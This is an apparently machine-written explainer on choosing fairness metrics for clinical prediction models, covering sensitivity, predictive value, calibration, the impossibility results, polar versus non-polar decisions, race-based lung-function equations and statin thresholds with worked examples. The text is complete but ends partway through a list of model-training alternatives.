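# Choosing Fairness Metrics for Clinical AI: Why a Criterion That Suits One Medical Use Can Mislead in Another

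## What do fairness metrics measure, and why can they not all be met at once?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a condition now or develop one within a set time. Examples in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* include risk scores for cardiovascular disease, screening scores for type 2 diabetes, and artificial intelligence models that predict diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Doctors and hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to treat, whom to test and whom to see first.

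A model can work well on average and still work badly for some patients. A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's results across groups of patients who share an attribute such as sex, age band, ethnicity or income level. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) counted 63 of these metrics in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. Most of them measure the gap between groups in an ordinary measure of accuracy, so a reader needs to understand those ordinary measures to follow the disputes about fairness.

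### From patient data to a decision

A model uses data from a patient's record (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, perhaps a scan) to calculate a score. The score is usually an estimated probability, so 0.10 means a 10% risk. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score at or above which the model flags a patient for treatment, testing or priority. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. With a lower threshold, the model flags more of the patients who have the condition, but also more of those who do not.

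Once the threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four categories. The counts below come from a worked example in *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020), in which 20 of 100 patients have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 true positives | 16 false positives | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives | 64 true negatives | 68 |
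| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has or will develop the condition, here 20%. The columns give two measures. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. (Doctors more often quote specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.) The top row gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 16 out of 32, or 50%.

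A patient who has the disease would want to know how often the model flags people like her, which is its sensitivity. A doctor looking at a flag does not yet know who has the disease, and wants to know how often flags are correct, which is the positive predictive value. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, whereas sensitivity need not. Neither measure accounts for how harmful an error is. Net benefit does, by weighting false positives by their harm and subtracting them from true positives.

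Two further measures describe the score itself and need no threshold. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it gives a 10% risk should have the outcome. The AUROC (the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every risk estimate from a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients' ranking stays the same. A model that gives every patient the group's average risk is perfectly calibrated for that group, but its scores can't help a doctor identify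 which patients are ill.

### Five ways to compare groups

The table lists the five criteria that come up most often in the medical debate. Y = 1 means that the patient has the condition, and D = 1 means that the model flags the patient. S is the score, and G is the patient's group, either a or b. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "among patients for whom".

| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
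|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The model flags the same share of each group | P(D=1 ∣ G=a) = P(D=1 ∣ G=b) |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity is the same in each group | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G=a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G=b) |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and the false positive rate are both the same in each group | P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, G=a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, G=b), for y=1 and y=0 |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value is the same in each group | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, G=b) |
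| Calibration within groups | In each group, a share s of the patients with score s have the condition | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, G=g) = s, for every s and for g=a and g=b |

Analysts turn a criterion into a metric by taking the difference or the ratio between two groups' values. For demographic parity, the ratio is called the disparate impact ratio. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), its customary cut-off of 80% comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. That rule treats a hiring process as suspect if a protected group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

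Demographic parity is the only one of the five that ignores who is actually ill. Hardt and colleagues object that a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that a perfect predictor fails it whenever prevalence differs, because it would flag a larger share of the group with more disease. Prevalence often differs between groups in medicine. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, a review of fairness in machine learning for health, give the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women than in men, and report that health researchers seldom use demographic parity because of such differences. They do see a use for it in checking whether a model assigns high risk disproportionately to some groups.

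Predictive parity and calibration are easy to confuse. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the groups' scores may be spread differently above it. Suppose patients with a risk of 10% or more are flagged. In one group, half of the flagged patients have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk, so 15% of them turn out to have the condition. In the other group, half have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, so 30% turn out to have it. Every individual estimate is correct, but a flag is twice as likely to be right in the second group.

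### The same test in two groups

Paulus and Kent use their example to show how the same test performs in two groups with different prevalence. The 100 patients in the table above are group A. Group B also has 100 patients, but 30 of them have the condition. The test has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups. In group B, it flags 24 of the 30 patients with the condition and 14 of the 70 without it. So 24 of the 38 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 63%, compared with 50% in group A. Among unflagged patients, about 6% have the condition in group A and about 10% in group B.

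So equalized odds holds, but a positive result means something different in each group, and so does a negative result. A doctor who knew this would interpret the same result differently depending on the patient's group.

Suppose the hospital would rather have a test result mean the same thing in both groups. It must then set the test in group B so that, as in group A, half of the flagged patients and only about 6% of the unflagged ones have the condition. Paulus and Kent do this by, in effect, lowering the threshold in group B while keeping the test's ability to separate ill from healthy patients constant. Sensitivity in group B rises to about 91%, and the false positive rate rises from 20% to about 39%.

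| | Group A (prevalence 20%) | Group B (30%), equal error rates | Group B (30%), equal meaning of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 16 | 24 | 27 |
| False positives | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| False negatives | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| True negatives | 64 | 56 | 43 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | about 91% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | about 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 63% | 50% |
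| Unflagged patients who have the condition | about 6% | about 10% | about 6% |

(The counts in the last column are rounded to whole patients; the percentages come from the unrounded figures.)

A healthy patient in group B is now almost twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group A. The test also misses fewer ill patients in group B, which partly makes up for this. But no setting of this test gives both groups the same error rates and also makes a given result indicate the same chance of illness in both.

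### Why the numbers cannot be reconciled

The obstacle is arithmetic, and a few lines are enough to derive it. Take a group of N patients with prevalence p. The number with the condition is pN, so the number of true positives is sensitivity × pN. The number without it is (1 − p)N, so the number of false positives is the false positive rate × (1 − p)N. Write PPV for positive predictive value. Among flagged patients, false positives stand to true positives as (1 − PPV) stands to PPV. Put the two counts into that ratio, solve for the false positive rate, and the result is:

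false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

For group A, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.20, as expected. For group B, the first term, the odds of having the condition, is 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. To keep PPV at 50% with a sensitivity of 91%, the false positive rate must be 0.43 × 1 × 0.91, or about 39%. With sensitivity at 80%, it would still be about 34%, so the test would be worse for group B than for group A, which has the same sensitivity with a 20% false positive rate.

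Chouldechova published this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates and equal PPV, the ratio of the false positive rate to sensitivity has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, whatever cut-off the court picks. Both sides' figures were correct, but they were defending different criteria, which could not both hold for that program.

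Chouldechova proved that if prevalence differs between two groups and a test has the same PPV in both, it cannot also have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in both. Equal prevalence removes the conflict. When prevalence differs, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that the only exceptions are two extreme cases, a test that produces no true positives and a test that produces no false positives. The second case includes perfect prediction, but also a test that misses one case in five in both groups and never raises a false alarm, because its PPV is 100% in both.

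In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a companion result for scores. Their first requirement is calibration within groups. The second is that patients with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for patients without it. The last two requirements are the counterpart of equalized odds for a score with no threshold applied. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or the data allow perfect prediction.

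To prove this, let p be the share of a group's patients who have the condition, x the average score of those without it, and y the average score of those with it. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal p. For example, if 20 patients in 100 have the condition, the 100 scores must add up to 20. Therefore (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this equation must hold for two values of p. That is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that every healthy patient scores zero and every ill patient scores one. In a medical example from Kleinberg and colleagues, more women than men carry a disease. Any test that estimates the risk of being a carrier must then do at least one of three things: skew its estimates for at least one sex, give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy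 people of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

When prevalence is equal across groups, the three conditions can all be met, but a model can still fail to meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions are compatible by using a score that gives everybody the same number. An informative score that meets all three may not exist for a given set of patients, and if it does, there is no particular reason to expect the usual training methods to find it.

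Demographic parity can also conflict with equal error rates. The share of a group that a test flags equals p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is prevalence. If two groups have the same error rates, their flagging rates differ by the difference in prevalence multiplied by (sensitivity − false positive rate). In the example above, that is 10 percentage points × 0.6, or 6 points, which matches the 32 flags in group A and 38 in group B. If prevalence differs, this gap is zero only when sensitivity equals the false positive rate, which means the test flags ill and healthy patients equally often. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, also conclude that the two criteria require equal base rates or a random classifier. They give the example of an invented bank that preselects 30% of mortgage applicants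 who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both age groups, and so meets both criteria but selects no better than chance.

Calibration and demographic parity conflict even more directly if parity applies to the scores themselves. Calibrated scores average to the prevalence within each group, so if prevalence differs between groups, the average scores must differ too, even with perfect prediction.

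These results apply to full criteria, and weaker pairs can be met together. If a model flags 32 patients in each of groups A and B, with 16 true positives in each, both demographic parity and predictive parity hold, but sensitivity is 80% in group A and 53% in group B. Equal opportunity can also hold alongside predictive parity if the false positive rate is allowed to differ between the groups, as in the 34% case above. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for scores that meet such weaker combinations when one type of error is much worse than the other.

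The theorems also concern exact equality, while hospitals work with approximate equality, so the size of the difference in prevalence matters. Smola and Smola prove that, for a calibrated score, a weighted average of the two gaps in average score between groups (one among patients with the condition, one among patients without it) must be at least the difference in prevalence multiplied by the score's average distance from the true outcome, which is 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for those without. If prevalence differs by 10 percentage points and the score is on average 0.25 away from the true outcome, the weighted average of the gaps must be at least 2.5 points. If prevalence differs by only one point, the minimum is 0.25 points, which few clinicians would worry about. Gao and colleagues also note that allowing small deviations makes it possible to satisfy several criteria together.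 The impossibility results therefore matter most for conditions whose frequency differs widely between groups, and they hardly justify a large gap between groups whose prevalence is nearly the same.

Checking more criteria does not solve the problem either. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that a model can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still violate another, as long as the groups' data differ at all. This is true even when prevalence is equal.

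### Where the metrics came from

Most of these criteria come from outside medicine. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests proposed competing definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all be met at once. The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS. That same year, Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, using FICO credit scores, which American lenders rely on. Matos and colleagues found that only 19 of the metrics they catalogued were designed for health care, and they note that computer scientists often tested the others on problems such as reoffending and credit.

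The term "equal opportunity" fits the lending example, where Y = 1 stands for a borrower who repays and D = 1 for getting the loan. It meant that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In a hospital, the same formula compares across groups how often the model flags patients who have a disease, and being flagged may lead to a bed in intensive care, a biopsy or a daily tablet. Paulus and Kent call a decision polar when everyone being scored wants the same result, such as a high score for loan applicants or a low one for defendants. They argue that much of medicine is different, because a patient weighing up a treatment usually wants an accurate estimate, as the doctor does. For example, a man at low risk of a stroke does not benefit from a score that leads to him being prescribed a blood thinner.

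## How can the same score be fair in one use and unfair in another?

Suppose a calculator estimates a man's risk of a heart attack within ten years at 12%. He and his doctor might use that figure to decide whether he should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A health system might instead use it to fill the last places in a prevention program, and a woman whose risk is 11% could then miss out because his is higher. The score is equally accurate in both uses, but only the second gives someone else a reason to object to it.

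Fairness therefore requires different things in different uses, depending on whether patients gain from a high score, whether there is enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, what harm each kind of error does and to whom, and whether the patient has a say in the decision.

### What patients want from a score

Paulus and Kent distinguish polar from non-polar decisions by what the patient wants from the score. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to take a statin, the patient wants accuracy, because an overestimate can lead to needless treatment and an underestimate can lead to a missed benefit.

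In a positively polar decision, everyone being scored wants to rank high because a high score brings something that not everyone can have. In a negatively polar decision, a high score leads to an intervention that people experience as coercive or punitive, so they want a low score even if a high one would be accurate.

| Decision | Examples | What the patient wants | Error that harms the patient |
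|---|---|---|---|
| Non-polar | A statin; a prostate biopsy after a raised blood test | An accurate score | Too high or too low |
| Positively polar | A donor organ; a place in intensive care | A high score | Too low |
| Negatively polar | Involuntary commitment; child-abuse screening; quarantine | A low score | Too high |

Paulus and Kent claim that fairness between groups is at issue only in polar decisions, where the two parties' interests can diverge. They draw on the idea from political philosophy that questions of justice arise when people's claims conflict, while other values matter more when people share a purpose. A lender wants its money back and an applicant wants the loan, whereas a doctor and a patient discussing a statin both want the right decision.

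When poor data or design makes a model less accurate for one group of patients, Paulus and Kent call this bias and want developers to correct it in every use. But they consider criteria that compare how groups fare, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, relevant only when the decision is polar.

A simulation by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* shows how this affects the choice of metric. It used 2 million imaginary patients in two groups. The model tested was the same formula that had generated the patients' outcomes, so it could not be wrong about either group.

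| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| AUROC | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Average calibration error | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 42% | 78% |
| False positive rate at a 10% threshold | 19% | 54% |
| Positive predictive value at a 10% threshold | 14% | 18% |

If the flag only prompts a conversation about a statin, nobody has a complaint, because every patient gets an accurate estimate and people with the same risk get the same advice. Sensitivity is higher in group B only because more of its members have a risk above 10%.

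Suppose the flag secures a scarce treatment. Of the patients who will have the outcome, 58% in group A don't receive it, compared with 22% in group B. If the flag instead triggers a quarantine, it confines 19% of the harmless people in group A and 54% of those in group B. Ladin and colleagues warn that gaps like these can lead people to conclude wrongly that a model is invalid for one group, and their simulation supports this. But a valid model can still distribute a benefit or a burden very unevenly, and a hospital has to judge that separately.

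### Guidelines that use the distinction

GUIDE is a 2024 consensus guideline with 31 items. A panel of 14 experts voted on each item over five meetings, and an item needed support from at least 75% of the panel. The panel focused mainly on whether a model should use race as a predictor, and it wrote separate rules for shared decisions and for allocation.

For shared decisions, the panel puts accuracy first. It accepts race as a predictor only if its effect is statistically robust, adds to other available information, and is large enough to change the decision for some patients. For allocation, the panel says the decision to include race should depend mainly on whether doing so would reduce disparities. It also asks for a "fairness assessment" of how the model would distribute the resource across racial or ethnic groups, followed by continuous audits. The panel endorses no single criterion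 for that assessment, on the grounds that fairness criteria conflict.

The panel recommends AUROC and calibration over measures that depend on a threshold for checking whether a model is valid in each group. It also urges great caution in adapting a model to a clinical decision it wasn't made for. A hospital that has checked a risk score for use in consultations still hasn't shown that the score is a fair way to ration a clinic's places.

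Ladin and colleagues say that Evans, Johnson and Lin's 2023 report for the US Preventive Services Task Force starts from the same framework. The Task Force makes recommendations on preventive care, which patients can usually accept or decline, so the framework suits much of its work. The Task Force sees a role for shared decisions across the whole range of its recommendations (*Collaboration and Shared Decision-Making Between Patients and Clinicians in Preventive Health Care*, 2022).

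### Objections to the claim

Scarcity is often easy to miss. A prostate biopsy looks like a non-polar decision, but once the clinic has more referrals than appointments, each patient with a high score delays somebody else. Ladin and colleagues concede that a non-polar decision may become polar when resources run short. They also count deterioration alarms, which alert staff that a hospital patient is getting worse, among the models that directly allocate resources. The nurse who answers an alarm has to leave another patient, so the alarm allocates staff time even though it doesn't ration drugs or beds.

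In their diabetes example, Black Americans with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range) are about 35% more likely than white Americans with prediabetes to develop diabetes. A model without race, built on data from more than a million patients, underestimated Black patients' risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle program to the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of those selected under that model and 51% under a model that included race. The underestimate misleads a Black patient who is deciding on her own whether to change her diet. In a program with limited places, it also means that someone at lower risk gets her place. Checking calibration within groups would reveal the error in both uses, but measuring its effect on access to the program also requires counting who gets the places.

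The patient may also have little part in the decision. The Task Force affirms that patients have a right to be informed and involved, but CTAC's 2022 summary of its statement includes a call for more evidence on whether shared decisions reduce inequities, and for ways to help primary care clinicians find time for them. A hurried doctor may follow the flag without consulting the patient. If that happens more often in one group, the score will replace the patient's choice more often in that group, and no metric calculated from scores and outcomes will show the difference. An unconscious patient in intensive care can't take part at all, yet a prediction of death may influence whether doctors continue treatment.

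Unequal follow-up is a problem even if the score is accurate and treatment is plentiful. Suppose a cancer test has 80% sensitivity in two groups, but 90% of flagged patients in one group have a biopsy and only 60% in the other. The whole process then finds 72% of cancers in the first group and 48% in the second, even though the test meets equal opportunity and its scores may be perfectly calibrated. Paulus and Kent could fairly reply that the unfairness lies in access to biopsies, not in the score. A hospital still needs to know about the difference, which it can find only by counting how many patients in each group complete each step.

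Accurate predictions can also be scarce, because recruiting patients for research costs money. The Framingham Heart Study, which produced an influential heart-risk score, recruited from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts, and the score could lead doctors to overtreat some ethnic minorities and undertreat others. Paulus and Kent classify this as bias. They describe a later set of equations, with separate models for white and African American patients, as the remedy. But a study can't spend the same recruitment money on two groups, so patients' interests can conflict before anyone calculates a score, even if every later decision is non-polar.

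The distinction holds despite these objections, but it applies to a decision as a particular clinic carries it out, not to a disease or a model. The claim that fairness between groups is an issue only in polar decisions is most convincing when treatment is plentiful, follow-up is equally available and the patient has a real choice. A clinic has to check whether those conditions hold, because it can't infer them from the type of treatment. Some estimates also serve both kinds of decision. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses, where the patient wants accuracy, and to decide priority for a transplant, where a worse result helps the patient.

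### Missed appointments: a longer wait or a lift to the clinic

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when clinics use machine learning to predict which patients will miss an appointment, then double-book based on those predictions. The scheduling software is designed to minimize a combined measure of patients' waiting time and staff overtime and idle time. To do this, it puts the patients most likely to be absent into double-booked slots or the slots right after them. Double-booking avoids an idle slot if one patient is absent, but if both come, someone has to wait.

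At the large specialty clinic in the study, Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments, and state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, Healthcare IT News reported, and removing socioeconomic factors did not eliminate the gap.

A clinic could use the same prediction to decide which patients to phone with a reminder or offer transport, so a high score would bring help. The two groups of 100 patients from Paulus and Kent's worked example show how the direction of the harm reverses. Here, "having the condition" means missing the appointment, which 20% of group A and 30% of group B will do. This case uses the version of the test in which half of the flags in each group are correct.

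| | Group A | Group B | If a flag means double-booking | If a flag means a reminder or transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | Hides the harm | Hides who misses out |
| False positive rate | 20% | about 39% | Shows how many patients who would attend get a bad slot | Shows how much help goes to patients who would have come anyway |
| Sensitivity | 80% | about 91% | Makes group B look better served | Shows how many likely absentees get help |

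The same patients are flagged in both uses, but group B does worse under double-booking and better under reminders. Calibration and AUROC would not reveal the problem with double-booking, because a score can do well on both and still place more patients from one group in crowded slots. A demographic parity check does detect a difference, since the model flags 32 patients in group A and about 54 in group B. But that difference is the same in both uses, so it doesn't show whether group B is getting more help or more delay.

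For double-booking, the most direct measure is minutes spent in the waiting room by group, which Samorani and colleagues used. The false positive rate is the closest of the standard metrics, though it leaves out patients who wait because the slot before theirs was double-booked. For reminders, sensitivity matters most, because an unnecessary phone call does little harm. If the clinic offers rides on a minibus with only a few seats, false positives matter again, since each one may take a seat from somebody who can't otherwise get there.

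Samorani and colleagues removed the gap by having the scheduling software minimize the waiting time of whichever racial group it expected to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. The resulting schedules were about as efficient as those from the standard method. None of the methods they tried that ignored race was both fair and efficient. A clinic that tested only the accuracy of its predictions would have no reason to look for this remedy, which changes how the clinic uses them.

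### Lung function: disability pay, jobs and transplants

In spirometry, a patient breathes out hard into a device that measures the volume of air. Clinicians compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations that also adjusted for race, giving lower expected values for Black and Asian people. It published race-neutral equations in 2022.

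The change can be large for one person. A 72-year-old Black woman on the 2020 US waiting list for a lung transplant could breathe out 1.96 liters. That was 75% of the expected volume under the 2012 equations, and it is 65% under the new ones. The lower figure would have moved her up 150 places on a list of 1,399 and shortened her expected wait by 4.6 weeks.

Whether such a change is welcome depends on the use. The figures below are projections of what would happen if American institutions switched from the 2012 equations to the race-neutral ones. The payment and job figures are scaled up from a national health survey from 2007–2012.

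| Use | Result a person would want | Change for Black people | Change for white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' disability payments | Poor lung function | About $1.1 billion more a year | About $0.5 billion less a year |
| Eligibility for firefighting | Good lung function | 754,000 more adults fail the standard | 1.27 million fewer adults fail it |
| Position on the 2020 transplant list | Poor lung function | Up about 21 places on average (Black and Asian candidates together) | Down about 4 places on average (white and Hispanic candidates together) |

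A Black veteran could receive a higher disability payment and lose a firefighting job because the same breathing test result was recalculated. Some of these effects are smaller in practice than they look. The firefighting row includes adults who will never apply to be firefighters, and the US score for allocating lungs stopped using spirometry in a 2021 update.

AUROC hides nearly all of this because it averages performance over every possible threshold, whereas a payment or a job depends on one or two fixed cut-offs. When researchers used the two sets of equations to predict outcomes such as breathlessness, new asthma and death, the AUROC or its equivalent differed by at most about 0.01. But at the usual cut-off for abnormal lung function, the race-neutral equations raised both sensitivity and the false positive rate for most outcomes among Black participants, and lowered both among white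 and Hispanic participants.

For disability payments, the informative comparison is sensitivity, the share of disabled workers in each group who qualify. For firefighting, it is the false positive rate, the share of fit applicants whom the standard excludes, although the public also has an interest in excluding unfit applicants. For transplants, there is no cut-off, so changes in rank and waiting time are more informative. Demographic parity would show that the new equations classify more Black people as impaired, but not whether the extra cases are false positives or disease that the old equations missed.

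Calculating the first two rates properly requires an independent measure of who is disabled or fit for work. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, find only weak evidence that spirometry provides one. In early validation studies, doctors' estimates of exercise capacity from a breathing test differed from measured capacity by as much as 150%. So switching equations changes who gets paid, but it doesn't show that the money goes to the people who most need it.

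The choice of equation has long had financial consequences. In the 1990s Owens Corning, which ran an asbestos plant, argued that Black workers in Baltimore should not be able to join a lawsuit over lung damage because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. The adjustment set a lower standard for normal lung function in Black workers, so the same damage looked closer to normal. A Maryland judge rejected the argument in 1999.

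Reform has been slow and uneven. In July 2024 the editors of the American Medical Association's guides to rating impairment, which most US states use for workers' compensation, adopted a proposal to switch to race-neutral equations. A year later the change had still not been published, and federal rules still required race-based equations in certain programs for workers and veterans. Khazanchi and colleagues want doctors and agencies to encourage patients whom the old equations disadvantaged to seek a new rating. They also suggest accepting the old equations for a limited time, because some workers will lose compensation under the new ones.

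## Should error rates match when treatment starts at a fixed level of risk?

For statins, error rates usually should not match. Doctors suggest a statin when a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke is high enough for the drug to do more good than harm. An accurate score with one threshold for everybody will tend to have both a higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate in a group with more high-risk members, as in the simulation by Ladin and colleagues. Making the rates match would mean giving the drug to some people whose risk is too low to justify it, withholding it from others who would benefit, or both.

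### Deriving the threshold

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, start from the value of each of the four possible outcomes. Take a patient with probability p of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years if she goes untreated. If she takes a statin, she will turn out to be a true positive (TP) or a false positive (FP). If she doesn't, she will be a false negative (FN) or a true negative (TN). Write V for the value of an outcome to the patient, in any unit that suits all four. On average:

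value of treating = p × V(TP) + (1 − p) × V(FP)

value of not treating = p × V(FN) + (1 − p) × V(TN)

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have an event, V(TP) − V(FN). Let H be the harm of treating someone who would not, V(TN) − V(FP). Treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, where:

t / (1 − t) = H / B, so t = H / (H + B)

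For many years the American threshold for recommending a statin was 7.5%. Putting that into the formula gives H/B = 0.075/0.925, or about 1/12. A 7.5% threshold is therefore right if the benefit is about 12 times as large as the harm, which means accepting about 12 false positives for each true positive. With a 20% threshold, it would mean accepting only four false positives for each true positive.

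The committee that chose the 7.5% threshold in 2013 compared the number of people who must take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke with the number who must take it to cause one extra case of diabetes. At 7.5%, both moderate- and high-intensity treatment would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than they caused cases of diabetes. If the committee had counted the two harms as equally bad, the threshold would have been about 2.5% for moderate-intensity treatment and 6% for high-intensity treatment. It considered heart attacks and strokes worse than diabetes, which points to an even lower threshold. The ratio of 12 to 1 follows from the committee's choice of 7.5%, but the committee did not use the formula above or set out to find the ratio.

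Net benefit comes from the same quantities. Compared with treating nobody, a rule gains B for every true positive and loses H for every false positive. Dividing by B puts the result in units of true positives, and dividing by the number of patients, N, makes it an average:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the threshold that reflects the real balance of benefit and harm, even if a clinic uses a different cut-off. Statins prevent only some of the heart attacks that would otherwise happen, so not every true positive is a prevented heart attack. B is the average benefit across everyone who would have had a heart attack without treatment.

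The derivation doesn't use the patient's group. If B and H are the same in two groups and the score is calibrated in both, the same threshold gives each group its highest net benefit.

### Equal treatment, unequal error rates

Suppose a perfectly calibrated score assigns each person a risk of either 5% or 10%, and everyone above 7.5% gets a statin. Two groups of 1,000 people differ only in how many members are at each level of risk.

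| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 5% risk | 800 | 400 |
| People at 10% risk (all treated) | 200 | 600 |
| People who would have an event | 60 | 80 |
| True positives | 20 | 60 |
| False positives | 180 | 540 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 59% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 people | 5.4 | 16.2 |

In both groups, everyone with a 10% risk gets the drug and nobody with a 5% risk does. Yet the score would fail a test of equal opportunity, because it misses two-thirds of the events in group A and a quarter of those in group B. The 40 missed events in group A occur among 800 people who each have a 5% risk. The score doesn't distinguish those 40 people from the other 760, so catching every event would mean also treating 760 people who don't need the drug.

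The best way to achieve equalized odds with this score is to treat about 194 of the group A people at 5% risk, chosen by lot, and to withhold treatment from about 204 of the group B people at 10% risk. Sensitivity is then 49% and the false positive rate 39% in both groups. But both groups are worse off, with net benefit falling from 5.4 to 0.2 per 1,000 in group A and from 16.2 to 10.7 per 1,000 in group B. People with identical risks also now get different treatment.

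The difference in net benefit between the groups isn't a sign of unfairness either. Group B gains more because it has more events to prevent. Net benefit is most useful here for comparing two models or two thresholds within one group. (Comparing groups with each other calls for a different form, subgroup net benefit, which matters most when treatment is scarce.)

Such a comparison can reveal a fault that a calibration check would miss. A cruder score that assigned everyone in group B the group's average risk of 8% would still be calibrated, but it would put all 1,000 people above the threshold and cut net benefit from 16.2 to 5.4 per 1,000. People in group B would have good reason to complain if group A kept the better score.

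### Tests on patient data

Two studies from 2022 tested this reasoning on American patients. They used the risk thresholds of the time, which were 7.5% for considering a statin and 20% for high-intensity treatment. At that time, doctors estimated risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had separate versions for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

One team combined records from six long-running heart studies, covering 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 with no history of cardiovascular disease. The researchers divided these people into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black. They trained an ordinary model on 80% of the records, then made two alternatives. They recalibrated one separately for each group and trained the other with a penalty for differences between groups in error rates at the two thresholds, to bring it closer to equalized odds.

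They judged the models by threshold calibration error, which is the threshold minus the observed risk of people who score exactly at the threshold. If the threshold is 7.5% and people with that score turn out to have a 10% risk, the error is −0.025. A doctor who follows the 7.5% rule is then unknowingly starting treatment at a 10% risk.

| | Ordinary model | Recalibrated by group | Trained toward equalized odds |
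|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold calibration error at 7.5% | 0.012 | −0.001 | 0.033 |
| Observed risk of people with a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Threshold calibration error at 20% | 0.006 | 0.00 | −0.236 |
| Observed risk of people with a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20% | about 44% |

The penalty brought error rates closer together, reducing the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But a doctor using the penalized model would have started ordinary treatment at a true risk of about 4%, and high-intensity treatment only at about 44%. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.822 compared with 0.827.

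By contrast, recalibrating by group made the scores more accurate in every group at the 7.5% threshold and widened the differences in false negative rates. It worked less well at 20%, where Black men's risk went from slightly overestimated to underestimated by about 7 points. The margin of error at that threshold was wide because the test set had only 2,562 people, and few of them had risks that high. The −0.236 estimate is uncertain for the same reason (95% interval −0.335 to −0.129), but even −0.129 would mean starting high-intensity treatment at a true risk of about 33%.

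Pfohl and colleagues had far more data: insurance records for about 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never had a statin prescription. The ten-year risk of an event ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients. They compared ordinary training on everybody with several alternatives:

- a separate model for each group;
- a penalty for differences between groups in AUROC or in average prediction error;
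- training that concentrates on whichever group the model serves worst;
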